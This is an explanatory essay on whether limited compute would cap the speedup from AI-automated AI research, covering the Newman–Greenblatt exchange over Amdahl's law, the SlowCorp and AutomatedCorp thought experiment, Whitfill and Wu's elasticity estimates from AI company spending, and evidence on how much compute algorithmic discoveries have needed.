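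AI 2027 had already answered a simpler version of the objection, in a passage that Newman quotes. The passage describes an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but no better at implementing them. If implementation takes half of the researchers' time and gets no faster, the company can run at most twice as many experiments. But progress also depends on how valuable each experiment is. If the experiments the AI chose were three times as valuable, research could be up to six times as fast, even though implementation had not sped up at all.

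Newman thought this answer treated research too much like a product of two factors, when it involves many different activities and a gain in one can't always make up for a delay in another. He also expected AIs to be able to implement experiments long before they became good at choosing them. Lifland disagreed in the comments. He saw some early signs that research taste is fairly easy to automate, though he advised readers to treat them with caution. He also thought taste multiplies progress without depending on many separate skills.

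Another commenter asked where the AIs would get their taste. They could see many more experimental results, learn more than humans do from each result, or deliberate at great length. They might also learn a lot from the company's research logs and interviews with its staff. Seeing many more results would require chips, so if the AIs relied on that, a compute shortage would also slow the improvement of their taste.

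### What the milestones rule out

In the same discussion, Newman gave an example in which AI development consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AIs are little help with ten of them. At least 1% of the work then keeps its old speed, so progress can be at most 100 times as fast.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that a superhuman AI researcher can't have gaps like these, because AI 2027 defines it as doing the whole job as well as the best humans and 30 times as fast. Even the ten slowest activities would then go 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. Newman objected that AIs might be so bad at some activities that speed wouldn't help, since a huge number of fast AIs with poor judgment would still choose poor experiments. Greenblatt answered that such a company would not yet have reached the milestone, so the disagreement was about how long that would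 take.

Greenblatt also compared AI research with pure mathematics, which he assumed for simplicity gains nothing from computers. If each of the 1,000 best mathematicians had a billion copies, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, he would expect mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematicians also do many kinds of work, so variety alone can't explain a low limit on the speedup of AI research. He concluded that anyone who expects such a limit has to base the argument on compute, which Newman's essay barely mentioned.

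Newman largely agreed. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), he explained that he had taken "AI researcher" to mean people with that job title, while the milestone covers every activity needed to produce better models. He withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AIs reached each milestone, and said he might expect the milestones themselves to take longer. He still found the very high speedups hard to believe, although he allowed that his intuition could be wrong. One doubt was whether a company could achieve them with roughly fixed supplies of compute, data and human experts.

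The definition rules out tasks that AIs do badly, but it can't rule out waiting for a training run, because chips do that work. If waiting takes up 20% of a project and the AIs can't shorten the experiments or learn more from each one, research can go at most five times as fast. The definition also doesn't rule out human bottlenecks for the superhuman coder, which is assumed to leave other parts of the job to people.

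Greenblatt estimated that better taste and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He guessed that a company's best employee uses compute about ten times as well as its median one, and extrapolated two more such gaps. The resulting estimate is higher than the factor of 6.25 from the survey behind AI 2027, but he still thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high. He also thought its human-only times were somewhat too long, which would partly offset this, and expected a somewhat slower takeoff overall.

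### Three imaginary companies

In the comments on Newman's follow-up, Greenblatt asked him to imagine an AI company with only 300 employees, each 100 times slower than normal and no better than the median American machine-learning researcher. He suggested that this company would make much slower progress than OpenAI even with OpenAI's compute, and asked why faster, better and more numerous researchers wouldn't then make much faster progress.

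He developed the idea in May 2025 in a guest post for the AI Futures Project's blog, which Lifland helped to write. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compared three companies with the same total compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
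| Skill | All at the median of today's frontier companies | Today's mix, after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a future frontier company with human staff. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year at a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. That company would have 10 million chips, like NormalCorp, but its researchers would get only a fiftieth as much computing for each year of their own thinking. The table therefore gives AutomatedCorp 200,000 chips. That is one chip per researcher, compared with 2,500 per researcher at NormalCorp and 625,000 at SlowCorp.

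The number of AIs and their speed come mostly from AI 2027's estimates for the superhuman AI researcher. The 50-fold speed includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock. Greenblatt assumes that running the AIs takes a fifth of the company's compute. The table does not subtract this fifth, but if compute has a weight of 0.4, losing it slows research by less than 10%.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week, so NormalCorp would make at least 10 times as much progress with the same compute. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp increases working time by another factor of 50, and the staff also become better and more numerous. He concludes that AutomatedCorp should therefore progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times, close to the survey-based multiplier of 25.

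The staff grows fivefold in the first move and 50-fold in the second because large teams duplicate more of each other's work. With Davidson's exponent of 0.7, growing from SlowCorp's staff to NormalCorp's would multiply effective labor by 5^0.7, or about 3.1. With a much lower exponent of 0.3, the second move would multiply it by 50^0.3, or about 3.2. The two gains are therefore about equal, before any allowance for skill.

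The argument addresses people who think that SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would hardly be faster than NormalCorp. They would have to believe that extra labor stops helping at about the level of today's human researchers. Greenblatt asks them to imagine aliens who have the same compute as humans but think 50 times more slowly, and whose researchers are only as good as the median human researcher. If these aliens considered the same three companies, they would see the move to AutomatedCorp much as humans see the move from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. He argues that unless we can tell that we are not in the aliens' position, we should make the same guess for both moves.

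### Differences between the two moves

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several ways the moves may differ. People need time to start a project, so a continuous year of work may be worth more than 50 separate weeks. Fifty continuous years may also be worth more than 50 separate years, but Greenblatt expects a one-week limit to hurt more, so he suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. SlowCorp also loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of NormalCorp's best. If a few people produce most of the progress, SlowCorp loses more than AutomatedCorp gains.

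One commenter thought a speedup of 10 was more likely than 20, because 1,000 research groups working in parallel might make the same 20 discoveries 50 times over. Greenblatt replied that even with an exponent of 0.4, about the most pessimistic he had heard of, 50 times the staff would still be equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed. The AIs also think 50 times faster, which matters much more than their numbers.

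A harder objection to answer, also from the comments, is that companies have developed their methods around the current ratio of researchers to chips. SlowCorp's 800 people would suddenly have 625,000 chips each and would not know how to use them. If AI companies had always had so few researchers and so many chips, they would have learned to finish a training run in a day and automated far more of the routine testing. SlowCorp would then be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say by how much.

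So part of SlowCorp's imagined slowness comes from the sudden mismatch, which would give AutomatedCorp no matching benefit. The mismatch might even hurt AutomatedCorp at first, though its researchers would have 50 years of thinking time to adapt. This makes SlowCorp a poor basis for a figure like 10, but it doesn't establish what the right figure is.

Other readers questioned whether SlowCorp could use its chips at all. An ordinary large training run takes longer than a week, and using 50 times as many chips doesn't make it 50 times faster, because the chips have to exchange data. One commenter proposed giving SlowCorp 200,000 chips for 50 years and letting its staff work only 200 hours, spread evenly over that time. The commenter thought this version of SlowCorp would achieve much more than the original, though still far less than AutomatedCorp.

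Greenblatt's answer was to ignore such effects, which come from describing fast thinkers as people with more time. For example, AutomatedCorp seems able to train a model for five years on 50,000 chips. In calendar time, this would be a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the training run can be spread over that many. To remove the problem, he suggested imagining that SlowCorp has 10 million chips that each run 50 times faster than normal and AutomatedCorp has 10 million that each run 50 times slower.

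That fixes the comparison, but it also reveals a practical problem for AutomatedCorp, whose researchers think 50 times as fast. To them, a three-month training run would seem to last 12.5 years. In the comments on Forethought's note about compute bottlenecks, Davidson described a limit of this kind. If experiments must run one after another and can't be shortened beyond some point, progress depends on how many can run in sequence, and even more chips might not help. He didn't think the limit would be severe, because one would have to choose the numbers so that research gains a lot between the slow aliens' level and today's, and little afterward.

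### Wheat, water and the ceiling

Greenblatt and Lifland raise another possible asymmetry, which is that cutting one input can hurt output much more than increasing it by the same factor helps. A farmer with 100 times less water and the same land would grow much less wheat, but 100 times more water wouldn't help much. A well-run company spends on staff and chips until another dollar is worth about the same on either. SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp are both far from that balance, and AutomatedCorp may gain little from its extra labor, just as the farmer would gain little from extra water.

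The production function can quantify the wheat example. Ignoring differences in skill, SlowCorp has about 1/160 as much effective labor as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much. The first three columns below use the function fitted to AI 2027's assumption that research would go at 40% of its current speed with a tenth of the compute. The last column uses Davidson's equal weights for compute and labor.

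| | No ceiling (rho = 0) | Ceiling of 208 (rho = −0.2) | Ceiling of 22 (rho = −0.4) | Ceiling of 6 (rho = −0.4, equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp is slower than NormalCorp by a factor of | 21 | 46 | 77 | 39 |
| AutomatedCorp is faster than NormalCorp by a factor of | 21 | 15 | 11 | 4 |

SlowCorp does very badly in every column, so someone who expects a low ceiling can accept Greenblatt's first guess without contradiction. With a ceiling of 6, SlowCorp is 39 times slower, but AutomatedCorp is 4 times faster. A large slowdown for SlowCorp implies an equally large speedup for AutomatedCorp only if there is no ceiling, and whether there is one is the point in dispute.

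However, all three versions of the function fitted to AI 2027's assumption give a speedup of at least 10, including the one with a ceiling of 22. The comparison therefore gives some support to a multiplier of 10 to 20 for the first superhuman researchers. It doesn't show whether the speedup has a ceiling of 22 or no ceiling, and it provides no evidence for multipliers of 250 or 2,000, which would need far more labor or far better taste than AutomatedCorp has.

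Greenblatt gives two reasons to doubt that today's balance between researchers and compute is special. First, companies can't pay people to think 50 times faster, so their current mix of staff and chips partly reflects what they are able to hire. Second, the compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years since AlexNet without either researchers or compute becoming useless. He had already made the second point in a comment on Forethought's note, and Davidson accepted it as evidence against a low ceiling on total compute. Another commenter there pointed out that chips had also become vastly cheaper relative to wages. Companies would then have bought more chips per researcher unless the two were perfect complements, so the growth alone doesn't show how well one can replace the other.

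Davidson also answered an earlier version of the slow-alien comparison, in which the aliens thought only ten times more slowly than humans. If labor were the aliens' bottleneck, they wouldn't ask for more chips, because they wouldn't have time to write the code for the experiments they could already run. Human researchers do ask for more chips, which is some evidence that we are not in the aliens' position. With the ceiling of 22 from the table, ten times the compute would speed up today's research by about 60%, but SlowCorp's by only 8%.

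Still, he doubted that extra chips would be nearly worthless to the aliens. The aliens could use them to search automatically through possible designs, and evolution produced intelligence without any researchers. He said the alien case was probably the strongest argument against his preferred version of the bottleneck, though not a devastating one. But when he later discussed SlowCorp, he said he saw no equivalent of automated search for a company with many researchers and few chips. If there is none, chips can replace researchers more easily than researchers can replace chips, and Greenblatt's symmetry fails in the case that matters for AI 2027.

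### Which experiments are scarce?

Davidson's preferred version concerns near-frontier experiments, which he defined in the comments on Forethought's note as using 1% as much compute as training a frontier model. In his reply to *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, he repeated that the number of these experiments had not grown with total compute. He argued that if nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet, extra compute might well have stopped helping, because there wouldn't have been enough people to plan so many small experiments.

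Greenblatt wasn't sure he understood this view and replied with low confidence. The view seemed to require that lessons from small experiments stop carrying over to large models, or carry over less and less, which he found somewhat implausible. Davidson asked whether any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, could have led to tool use or reasoning models. Models that small may be too weak to learn these abilities, so the experiments would have shown nothing.

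Greenblatt also suggested that the AIs could deliberately aim for a smaller model. They might plan a final training run of about 10^25 operations, roughly a thousandth of the largest the company could run. The company could then run 1,000 times as many experiments at any given fraction of the final size. It would give up the equivalent of a bit more than four years of algorithmic progress, which the AIs would recover in about two and a half months at 20 times the normal pace. Davidson agreed that this was plausible.

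It also partly answers his point about GPT-2. Greenblatt assumes that by this stage, better algorithms would let the company train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 in a week on 100 chips. With 10 million chips, the company could train 100,000 such models at once, and models at that level can learn to use tools. The assumption may be too generous, and new abilities might again appear only in models too large to train in such numbers.

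Another commenter thought that companies have good reason to test ideas at large scale, because many methods that looked promising in small models brought no gain in larger ones or made them worse. They guessed, without inside knowledge, that AI companies usually test a new method with at least a hundredth of the final run's compute before adopting it. Greenblatt replied that if small-scale results never carried over, all past algorithmic progress would be irrelevant to future AI, yet companies still use older inventions such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The commenter accepted that old gains last, but expected each new one to need larger experiments than the one before.

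## Estimates from AI companies' spending (mid-2025)

AI companies decide every year how much to spend on researchers and chips. Their responses to changing prices could reveal sigma for AI research itself, without relying on estimates from factories. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale estimated sigma this way, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got 2.58 when they assumed that research needs compute, and about zero when they assumed that it needs near-frontier experiments. A sigma of 2.58 puts no ceiling on *AI 2027*'s multipliers, while a sigma of zero rules out even the smallest.

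### When growth becomes explosive

Whitfill and Wu use a version of the Jones formula with two inputs:

Increase in A per year = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is again software efficiency, K is research compute, L is research labor, and λ is the discount for parallel work. F is the constant-elasticity function, with weight a on compute. The exponent φ equals 1 − β in the earlier notation, so it is below 1 when ideas get harder to find.

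Once AIs do the research, L grows in proportion to A while K stays fixed. Whether A then grows explosively, with a growth rate that rises without limit, depends on sigma:

| Sigma | Condition for explosive growth | The same condition in terms of r |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − a)λ > 1 | (1 − a) × r > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | No value of r is enough while ideas get harder to find |

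When sigma is below 1, F has a ceiling, and extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing. Growth could then be explosive only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that a fixed human staff would also produce explosive growth. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

These conditions describe the very long run. *AI 2027* requires research to go 2,000 times faster, not infinitely fast, so a sigma slightly below 1 could fail to meet them and still allow large multipliers.

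### Inferring sigma from prices

The method assumes that each company buys the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants to do. If H is the number of human researchers, w is their wage and p is the price of a unit of compute, this implies:

ln(K/H) = constant + sigma × ln(w/p)

Suppose the price of compute fell tenfold relative to wages. With a sigma of 1, companies would use ten times as much compute per researcher, and each input's share of the budget would stay the same. With the manufacturing figure of 0.7, they would use only five times as much, and compute's share would shrink. With a sigma of 2.58, they would use 380 times as much.

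The formula ignores the growing size of models, so Whitfill and Wu also tried a version like Davidson's, in which research needs near-frontier experiments. They count these as follows:

E = x × K/T

T is the compute that goes into training the company's models, so K/T is the number of full-size training runs that the research compute could pay for. The factor x allows for smaller tests. If a run a thousandth of the full size teaches researchers as much as a full one, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the regression becomes:

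ln(K/H) = constant + sigma × ln(w/p) + (1 − sigma) × ln(T)

Each observation is one company in one year. The table shows the estimates of sigma, with standard errors in brackets:

| Sample | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards (16) | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 (23) | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
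| DeepMind only (11) | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |

Sigma cannot be negative in this model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A sigma of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements, so adding one without the other achieves nothing.

The two versions disagree because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a full-size experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which implies that they were substituting it for other things. But models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so full-size experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Measured by that price, the growing share implies that companies found experiments hard to replace.

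### Weaknesses in the data

The headcounts come from PitchBook, a financial data company, and include operations and product staff as well as researchers. This doesn't affect the estimated growth in compute per researcher if researchers stayed the same fraction of the staff. But companies probably hired many people outside research when they began selling products, in which case compute per researcher grew faster than estimated.

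The average wages come from company accounts for DeepMind through 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, assuming salary is 40% of total pay. They priced compute using cloud rental rates and guessed which chips each company had in each year. Simulating errors in all these inputs roughly doubled the standard errors, to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for near-frontier experiments. The 95% interval for the near-frontier estimate then extends up to about 0.72, just enough to include the manufacturing figure.

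The weakest input is research compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, and took training compute from public estimates for released models. A reader of an early version calculated that this gives OpenAI about $30 million of research compute for 2023 and 2024 together, although the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied, correctly, that an error of constant size would change the regression's intercept but not sigma, but nobody knows whether the error was constant.

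The ratio itself is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts all research compute outside final training runs as experimental. That was an estimated 90% of OpenAI's total in 2024. By this count, OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for training, rather than a third as much. Most of the difference probably comes from what each source calls training.

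For the near-frontier version, a fixed ratio does more damage. If K is always T/3, then E is always x/3, and the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that their near-frontier estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. Putting T/3 in place of K also leaves training compute on both sides of the equation:

ln(T) − ln(H) = constant + sigma × ln(w/p) + (1 − sigma) × ln(T)

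The regression explains 98% of the variation, but much of that is training compute predicting itself. Training compute varies by orders of magnitude, far more than headcount does, so the fit would be close even if the theory were wrong. Subtracting ln(T) from both sides shows what remains to be explained:

ln(H) = constant − sigma × ln(w/p) + sigma × ln(T)

The estimate of sigma no longer uses research compute. It now depends on whether companies employed fewer people when wages were high relative to the price of compute, after adjusting for the size of their models. The data show no clear relationship, which is weak evidence that researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

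A sigma of zero also conflicts with the companies' hiring. Cunningham and colleagues report, from the same data, that headcounts at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. If E never changed and extra researchers were useless without more experiments, the companies would have had no reason to expand their research staff. Either the number of experiments grew, or extra researchers were useful without more experiments, or most of the new staff did other work.

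Whitfill and Wu argue that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of sigma. When they added it, the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. This test doesn't work well here because any error in the training compute figures also goes into K, so adding training compute can shift the estimate even if the raw-compute version is right.

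### Do companies buy the cheapest mix?

Both versions assume that companies can adjust their staff and chips freely. One commenter on the early version doubted this, guessing that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its research 1.5 times, and doubling its chips 1.18 times. If so, a company that minimized its costs would spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on chips, but Anthropic spent more on chips.

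The guesses may be wrong, but such a gap would make sense because a company can order chips faster than it can find and train good researchers. Compute per employee would then rise because hiring is slow, which would wrongly appear as easy substitution in the raw-compute regression. Whitfill agreed that hiring costs and bulk discounts on chips could bias the estimate.

A related problem is that demand from the AI companies may itself affect wages. To address this, Whitfill and Wu also ran the regressions with local wages for skilled workers as a stand-in for the wages the companies paid. This gave estimates of 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments. The change doesn't address slow hiring, which would weaken the link between staff numbers and wages in any labor market.

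Like the manufacturing estimates, the data can't show what faster or smarter researchers would achieve. If speed or research taste can save compute in ways that extra researchers can't, a sigma estimated from ordinary hiring would be too low for *AI 2027*'s AIs.

### A correction for better algorithms

Another commenter pointed out that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the price of useful compute had fallen faster than the rental price of chips. Whitfill and Wu accepted this, assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, and reran the raw-compute regression. Sigma fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The August 2025 version of the paper describes this result in an appendix as "qualitatively similar" to the others, but a sigma below 1 would make compute and research labor complements rather than substitutes.

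A sigma of 0.89 corresponds to a rho of −0.11/0.89, or about −0.12, which is within Davidson's preferred range of −0.2 to 0. With equal weights on compute and labor, as in Forethought's example, the ceiling on research speed is 2^(0.89/0.11), or about 270 times today's pace. Statistical uncertainty alone gives sigma a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 1.10. The low end implies a ceiling of about 5 times today's pace, and the high end implies no ceiling.

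The correction also appears to contain a mistake. Better algorithms lower the price of useful compute, but they also increase the amount of useful compute that a company gets from its chips. The equation that Whitfill and Wu gave for the correction changes only the price. Adjusting both gives:

ln(A × K/H) = constant + sigma × ln(A × w/p)

The budget shares lead to the same conclusion without algebra. Better algorithms do not change how much a company spent on chips and on people. If compute's share of spending rose while compute got cheaper, sigma is above 1, and this holds even if the price actually fell more steeply.

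Treating every series as a steady trend gives a rough estimate of the size of the mistake. Under that assumption, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 imply that compute per employee grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, while the price of compute relative to wages fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Including algorithmic gains on both sides gives a sigma of about 1.5. This is a reconstruction rather than a new regression, and it has all the weaknesses of the data. Still, the 0.89 estimate should not count as evidence of a ceiling near 270.

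The commenter's point also matters because, as Davidson had noted, better software would multiply useful compute as well as AI labor. The condition for explosive growth is then r > 1, whatever the value of sigma. Whitfill and Wu had argued that a sigma below 1 makes an explosion implausible, but one of them said in the discussion that this argument had changed their view.

However, the two kinds of efficiency may not improve together, because experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers mostly use compute to run trained models. When sigma is below 1, the kind that improves more slowly limits the benefit of improving the other, and an explosion requires returns above 1 for both. The argument also fails for near-frontier experiments, which will need less compute only if the company stops making its frontier model more capable.

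### Consequences for the multipliers

The table shows how much research labor each estimate would require for three of AI 2027's multipliers, with equal weights, fixed compute and no discount for parallel work:

| Sigma | Ceiling | Labor for 25 (today = 1) | Labor for 250 | Labor for 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (raw compute) | None | 70 | 750 | 6,000 |
| 1.5 (both sides adjusted) | None | 110 | 1,600 | 14,000 |
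| 0.89 (price adjusted) | 270 | 5,700 | 8 million billion | Impossible |
| 0 (near-frontier experiments) | 1 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

With a sigma of 2.58, the 900-fold increase in labor from AI 2027's superhuman AI researchers would speed up research about 300 times, so the forecast's multiplier of 25 would be far too low. With a sigma of 0.89, the same labor would speed up research about 15 times. The ceiling at that sigma is 270, so a multiplier of 250 is possible in principle, but no company could supply enough labor to reach 250.

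The ceiling for a sigma of 0.89 also depends heavily on the weight given to compute. A later essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), puts compute's share of research spending at about 0.67. With that weight, the ceiling falls from 270 to about 26, barely enough for a multiplier of 25. With a weight of 0.4, which matches AI 2027's assumption about losing nine-tenths of the compute, the ceiling rises to about 1,700.

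Neither of the main estimates is believable over the whole range. With a sigma of 2.58 and equal weights, researchers with no chips would still make progress at about a third of today's pace, although they couldn't train any models. With a sigma of zero, doubling the number of researchers wouldn't speed up progress at all. Even the top of the wide interval for near-frontier experiments, 0.72, limits the speedup to about 6, which would allow AI 2027's multiplier of 5 but not 25.

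Whitfill and Wu hold x fixed in the near-frontier version, so research could exceed that version's speed limit if x changed. If AIs could learn as much as humans do from experiments a 25th of the size, the company could run 25 times as many, and research could go 25 times as fast even with a sigma of zero. Multipliers of 250 and 2,000 would require experiments 250 and 2,000 times smaller, or equally large gains from choosing better experiments. The largest multiplier possible in this version therefore depends on whether results from small experiments carry over to large models.

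### Later use of the estimates

Ho and Whitfill concluded that existing data could add little more and called for experiments. They also showed that an explosion could fail to happen even if there is no ceiling. Using OpenAI's growth in staff, compute and software efficiency, they derived a formula that gives an r of about 0.95. In the Cobb-Douglas case, weighting this by labor's share of about a third reduces it to roughly 0.3. Their higher estimates of r, based on counts of published papers, also fall below 1 after this adjustment. Greenblatt's similar calculation had given a higher result, 0.9, mostly because he gave labor a weight of 0.6.

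In autumn 2026, researchers were still citing the 2025 estimates but had not agreed on one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes them as ranging from perfect complements to substitutes. His own model uses a sigma of 0.61 from *GATE*, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and a software explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out experiment compute, so this result concerns how far AI labor can replace human labor and doesn't test the compute objection.

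In their paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call their own 2025 findings "inconclusive" and say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with training compute. They propose that AI companies give teams random amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper version would use AI agents for the extra labor. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

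Three such answers would in principle be enough to calculate the weight of compute, sigma and the discount for parallel work. But doubling the number of researchers has almost the same effect whether rho is 0 or −0.4, and no manager can estimate the effect precisely enough to distinguish the two. The difference is larger with ten times the labor, which would make research 3.2 times as fast if rho is 0 and 2.4 times as fast if it is −0.4. No company could hire ten times as many researchers for an experiment, but a company might be able to get that much labor from AI agents.

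## Do algorithmic advances need large experiments? (2025 and 2026)

Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate assumes the usefulness of small experiments is fixed. If small experiments are enough to find and check improvements, automated researchers will be able to run many of them on a fixed stock of chips. But the compute bottleneck objection is strong if improvements show up only in models close to the company's largest.

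Scale can matter when researchers discover an improvement, when they confirm that it works in a large model, and when the company benefits from it. The published evidence suggests that discovery has usually required little compute. There is much less evidence about confirmation, because AI companies do most of it in private.

### The compute behind past inventions

To measure the cost of discovery, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Meta or DeepSeek had used each of them in building Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models with detailed documentation. Barnett read the paper that introduced each improvement and added up the compute for all the models trained in it. Some examples:

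| Improvement | Arithmetic operations | Hardware, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into word fragments) | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (keeps signals inside the network at a steady size) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to compute part of the Transformer) | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO (spreads a model's memory over many chips) | Negligible | 50 |

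By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model in 2025 took 10^25 to 10^26 operations, at least 250,000 times as many as all the experiments in the Transformer paper. About half of the 36 improvements would have been possible even if regulators had capped each project at either the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips. Nine of them needed almost no training runs, because they produce the same results faster and engineers only had to test them on enough chips.

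For the improvements that did need training runs, compute per paper grew about 2.5-fold a year, while training compute for notable AI models grew about 4.1-fold. Relative to the models they were meant to improve, these experiments therefore shrank by a factor of about 100 over ten years. This is evidence against the view that only near-frontier experiments matter, because the two growth rates would have matched if inventors had always needed a fixed fraction of a frontier training run.

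However, the count leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and everything that closed companies kept secret. It also includes only improvements that Meta or DeepSeek adopted, perhaps after compute-intensive tests of many others that didn't work. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Finding promising ideas may therefore take much less compute than working out which of them hold up at scale. If so, many more ideas from AI researchers would mostly lengthen the queue for large tests.

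### Gains that grow with scale

How much an improvement helps can also depend on the size of the model. A 2024 study by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by combining the gains from individual improvements. They measured how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. Most earlier studies assumed this saving is the same at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary.

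The researchers first trained small Transformers and swapped out individual components, such as the optimizer, to see how much compute each one saved. Most cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. They then compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer reached a modest level of performance with 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Similar overlap between savings may also have inflated AI 2027's discarded estimate of 417.

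At a higher level of performance, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose to a factor of 29. Extrapolating the trend gave about 77 for a typical training budget in 2017 and the following gains for 2023:

| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Compute saved at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
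| Other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two gains grow with scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. With a very small training budget of 10^16 operations, ten years of algorithmic progress might have brought only a 20-fold saving, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give.

The total depends on a long extrapolation, from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 operations to the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22. An earlier version of the study extrapolated to 10^23 and got a total of more than 20,000. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. The finding that two large gains make up most of the total is more robust than the total itself, because it held when Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% either way.

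The 88% does not measure how much progress would stop if compute stopped growing. The Transformer's gain was already about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, and six years of growing compute multiplied that by only another 4 or 5, to 352-fold. In *AI 2027*'s fixed-compute case, the company already has an enormous amount of training compute. If its AIs invented a successor as good as the Transformer, the company would get the full benefit at its current scale, but it would lose the extra benefit that old inventions bring as models grow.

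That loss still affects forecasts, because forecasters usually estimate r, the returns to research, from the measured trend in efficiency. If part of each year's gain came from scaling up old inventions, the trend overstates the contribution of new research. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same algorithm. Their efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

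### What small experiments miss

The Transformer was easy to discover because it was clearly better even in tiny models. A better balance between model size and data was harder to find. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied how to divide a training budget between the two, and recommended spending too much of it on size. Their rule worked about as well as the later, corrected one at the scales they tested, and became wasteful only in larger models. The error came partly from the small scale of their experiments and partly from mistakes in method that a more careful small study might have avoided, such as leaving some parameters out of the count.

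*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also compared improvements at different scales and found that the most valuable ones tended to depend on compute, while others helped at every scale. In its small test model, the compute-dependent ones did nothing or made performance slightly worse, so a researcher with only that model would have discarded them. There may be other methods that work well only in large models, and a company that relied on small experiments would miss them.

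In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version of this problem. They write A for the quality of algorithms, T for training compute and C for the AI's capability:

Usual assumption: C = A × T

Extreme scale dependence: C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T start out equal, a thousandfold improvement in algorithms makes AIs a thousand times more capable under the first formula, but changes nothing under the second until the company gets more training compute. Under the second formula, AIs could therefore solve every research problem put to them and still not start an explosion.

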